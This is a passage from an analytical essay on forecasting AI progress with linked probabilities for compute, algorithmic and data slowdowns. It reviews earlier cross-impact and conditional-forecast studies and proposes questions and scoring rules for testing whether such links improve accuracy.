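The links don't change the mean of log effective compute, because the losses add. Slower compute lowers effective compute by 1.51 OOMs and slower algorithms lower it by 1.95, whether or not the other input slows. The expected loss is 0.38 × 1.51 + 0.283 × 1.95 = 1.12 OOMs, which depends only on the overall probability of each slowdown. But the mean of effective compute is 17% higher with the links, since almost all of it comes from the future in which neither input slows, and the links make that future more likely.

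Linking the events raises the median from 5.40 to 6.90 OOMs, a 32-fold difference. The increase is this large only because the forecast has just four possible outcomes. The three slower outcomes have a combined probability of 55% if the events are independent and 47% if they are linked, so the median moves from the third-slowest outcome to the fastest. If each outcome is instead the centre of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 OOM, the median is 5.86 without the links and 5.99 with them.

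The links have a larger effect when forecasters update on new evidence. If compute growth slows, the forecaster who assumes independence lowers the mean from 5.78 to 4.85 OOMs. The one who includes the links lowers it to 4.42 OOMs, a level of effective compute 2.6 times smaller than the independent forecast.

### Adding a data shortage

Now suppose that a data shortage occurs with probability 0.30, independently of the other events, and causes a loss of 1.5 OOMs only if compute has not slowed. This simplifies the earlier scaling-law example, where a fixed stock of text caused a loss of 1.48 OOMs over five years when compute quadrupled each year and 0.42 when it doubled.

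The shortage reduces growth in 19% of futures (0.30 × 0.62), which lowers the mean to 5.50 OOMs. Subtracting 1.5 OOMs in every future with a shortage would instead give a mean of 5.33, with effective compute about a third lower. If a shortage subtracts 0.42 OOM when compute has slowed, instead of nothing, the mean is 5.45.

With this non-additive effect, dependence can change the mean too. Fast-growing training runs use up the available text sooner, so a shortage is probably more likely if compute doesn't slow. Suppose the probability of a shortage is 0.40 if compute doesn't slow and still 0.30 overall. The mean then drops from 5.50 to 5.41.

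### Which judgment matters most

This table shows what happens when the forecaster raises one probability by 0.10 and leaves the others alone, without the data shortage:

| Judgment | Starting value | Change in mean (OOMs) | Change in chance that both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment stalls | 0.30 | −0.13 | +3.0 points |
| Compute slows if investment stalls | 0.80 | −0.07 | +1.5 points |
| Compute slows if investment doesn't stall | 0.20 | −0.15 | +3.5 points |
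| Algorithms slow if compute slows | 0.50 | −0.07 | +3.8 points |
| Algorithms slow if compute doesn't | 0.15 | −0.12 | None |

The mean is most sensitive to the estimated chance that compute growth slows without an investment stall, because 70% of futures have no stall. But the evidence allows almost any value for the chance that algorithmic progress slows if compute growth does, which makes that estimate much more uncertain than some of the others. The research equation used by Whitfill and colleagues implies that algorithmic growth would eventually halve, while Barnett's catalogue of experiments that used little compute suggests that it might hardly change.

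Raising that probability from 0.15 to 0.85 lowers the mean from 6.04 to 5.52 OOMs and raises the chance of a double slowdown from 6% to 32%, while raising the chance that compute slows without a stall from 0.10 to 0.30 lowers the mean from 5.93 to 5.63. The most useful judgment to improve is therefore how algorithms respond to compute.

Past data are of little help with it because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, the compute budgets of notable models have grown at a steady 4.1× a year.

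Part of the change in the mean comes from a change in the overall probability that algorithms slow. A forecaster who is confident in the overall figure of 0.283 has to lower one conditional probability when raising the other. For example, if the probability that algorithms slow when compute slows is raised to 0.70, the probability that they slow when compute doesn't has to fall to 0.03. The chance that both slow rises to 27%, but the mean stays at 5.78. The forecaster therefore needs to decide whether to trust the overall probability or the conditional ones before running a sensitivity test.

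### The price of the links

The independent forecast needs two probabilities, and the linked one needs five. Including the data shortage requires another probability and an estimate of how the shortage's effect depends on compute. Gordon's full matrix for the same four events would require 16 numbers.

Extra judgments don't necessarily make the mean less accurate. If every probability has a typical error of 0.10 and the errors are independent, the mean has a typical error of about 0.25 OOM with or without the links. But if all five errors in the linked forecast are in the same direction, the mean is off by 0.55 OOM.

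Errors of this size make the second decimal place meaningless. The difference between 5.50 and 5.33, which came from handling the data shortage correctly, is smaller than the typical error in either figure. The 19% chance of a double slowdown has a typical error of 6 percentage points, not much less than its 8-point difference from the independent forecast. A forecaster should publish a range for each result and report which conclusions hold across the whole range.

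A forecaster who estimated the probabilities from history instead would quickly overfit, producing numbers that match past accidents but predict badly. The years since 2012 contain fewer than three separate five-year periods. Estimating a probability of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10 requires 25 such periods in which compute slowed. If compute slows in 38% of periods, that is about 330 years of data.

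Shorter periods provide more data points, but many of them fall within the same investment boom, so they are far from independent. The relationships can also change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Relationships estimated from earlier years might not have held after that.

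### AI forecasts that use cross-impact methods or conditions

Cross-impact studies of AI are scarce. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) calls the method very complex but suggests that AI companies use it for particularly important decisions, for example to understand how competition might develop over several years. The existing application it cites appears to be *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022).

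That study is closer to morphological analysis, in which researchers list the possible states of each factor and examine the combinations. It has 14 factors with a total of 47 states, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers received 42 survey responses on the impact of each state and 79 on its likelihood. They told respondents to rate every state independently, then averaged the ratings of two states to score the pair, so nobody judged how one state would change the probability of another.

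Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the ratings, some above 0.99. Such a correlation shows that people rated two outcomes alike, not that one makes the other more likely. The likelihood ratings also aren't coherent probabilities, because respondents gave 42% to advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, 66% to 20–40 years and 43% to over 40 years, which add up to 151%. This matters less for the study's stated purpose, which was to map plausible futures without predicting which would happen.

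Other scenario projects have similar aims. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis to help build five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, describes its scenarios as "not predictions". Such work can help people plan, but it provides no probabilities to score.

Surveys with conditional questions come closer to a testable forecast. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate this much, and improvements after pretraining were the most likely to.

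The participants then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. METR concluded that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. Success on the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark was much less informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027. These medians could easily have been different, because there were so few participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

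For the *Conditional Trees* study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions about events that might shift estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of that risk. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the study's questions were nine times as informative on average as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

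A question about revenue from deep learning was among the five most informative, scoring about 13 times as high as a platform question about restrictions on compute. This supports including revenue when forecasting inputs, though the ranking might differ for forecasts of capability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the process is labour-intensive. The forecasting platform Metaculus has since posted four of the indicators as conditional questions for the public.

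Two later projects from the Forecasting Research Institute use AI progress as the condition. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. Their median forecast for annual economic growth in 2050 was 3.5% if that happened and 2.5% unconditionally. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four AI models predicted the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index six months ahead. When each assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Both projects estimate the consequences of AI progress but not how its inputs affect one another.

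Using AI models as forecasters would reduce the labour of eliciting conditional judgments, but some evidence suggests that they do poorly on these questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional ones. Its experts expect gradual improvement and are working on a new benchmark.

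*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested something close to Gordon's arithmetic. In one prompt, superforecasters told models to reason with conditional odds ratios. On 100 questions, this prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023 compared with a plain prompt. The models were older than today's, but the result shows that a procedure can follow the rules of probability and still reduce accuracy.

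### Questions for a fair test

None of these studies shows whether adding links between inputs makes AI forecasts more accurate. Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A test would therefore have to start with questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, such as these:

| Input | Example question |
|---|---|
| Compute | Will the largest known pretraining run in 12 months use at least 4× the compute of today's largest? |
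| Algorithmic efficiency | Within 12 months, will a model match today's best capability score with a quarter of the training compute? |
| Data | Within 24 months, will the largest openly documented training set have twice as many distinct tokens as today's? |
| Investment | In 6 months, will the quarterly capital spending of five named companies be at least 50% higher than a year earlier? |

Each question needs a named source and a fixed definition. "Training compute", for example, could include or exclude reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute, so the answer could depend on which definition is used.

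Effective compute is a poor forecasting target because nobody observes it directly. To define when two models perform equally well, METR had to imagine a panel of experts judging their economic value. The efficiency question above avoids this problem by adapting a check from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which looks for models that match earlier capability with less compute. The answer still depends on compute estimates, so the organisers should name the estimator in advance and exclude models without a reliable figure.

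Short deadlines are also a problem because algorithms respond to compute with a delay. Suppose compute growth halves and the research equation is right. With the earlier starting rates, average algorithmic growth over the next 24 months falls by 30% if λ, the return to research compute, is 1, and by 13% if λ is 0.25. Over six months, it falls by 13% and 4%, respectively. A question about whether algorithmic growth had halved would resolve "no" in all four cases, even though the link was real. The organisers should ask about smaller declines and treat the six-month results as weak evidence.

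### Recording and scoring the answers

For each pair of events, participants should give four probabilities that add up to 1: both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. The organisers can calculate the conditional probabilities from these, and can score the joint forecast whichever of the four outcomes occurs.

A random half of the participants could answer conditional questions directly instead, to test whether that format helps. Some could give multipliers, since Roponen and Salo cite evidence that people are better at judging relative sizes than at producing numerical values. In the worked example, slower compute multiplies the chance of slower algorithms by 0.50/0.283, or about 1.8. The organisers should publish all the answers, the scoring formula and the plan for combining participants before the forecast period begins.

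The scoring rule must be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score qualifies, and it extends to four outcomes by adding up the four squared errors. The linked forecast should then face three rivals:

- **The same probabilities without links.** This uses the participants' own overall probabilities and multiplies them. Any difference in score comes from the links alone.
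- **Separate extrapolation.** Each trend continues at its historical rate, with a range based on past errors.
- **A structural model.** Whitfill and colleagues' equation, with its parameters fixed in advance, converts a forecast of compute into one of algorithms and capability.

If the linked probabilities in the worked example are exactly right, the first comparison would need about 230 independent questions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. It would need this many because the linked forecast's expected Brier score is better than the independent forecast's by only 0.027 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.149. If the links moved the joint probabilities twice as far, about 30 questions would be enough, so the organisers should begin with pairs that participants consider strongly linked.

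Small differences in forecasting performance can be hard to detect. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a recent tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so the data gave almost no evidence about which team was better.

The organisers could get more cases by asking about individual developers and by repeating the questions every quarter. If one lab's compute grows more slowly than another's, comparing their later progress gives some information about the link. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a standing panel that answers questions about near-term AI progress and could take on this work. A separate group of AI models could answer the same questions.

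These cases would still share many causes. Labs copy one another's methods, and one surprise can make many forecasts wrong at once. Alexander notes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the previous year's combined survey forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue growth. The analysis should therefore group questions by period and developer when calculating uncertainty, rather than count 230 questions as 230 independent observations.

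A forecast could score well even if compute has no effect on algorithms, because falling investment could slow both. To test whether compute has an effect, participants would need to register a separate forecast for an event that cuts compute but leaves funding and staff mostly unchanged, such as an export ban. The organisers could then compare the affected developers with similar ones that kept their supply of chips.

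If the linked forecast beats the unlinked version but loses to the structural model, forecasters would do better to estimate the equation's parameters than to fill in a matrix. If the linked forecast loses to the unlinked version, the participants' judgments about the links have made the forecast worse, even if the inputs do affect one another.
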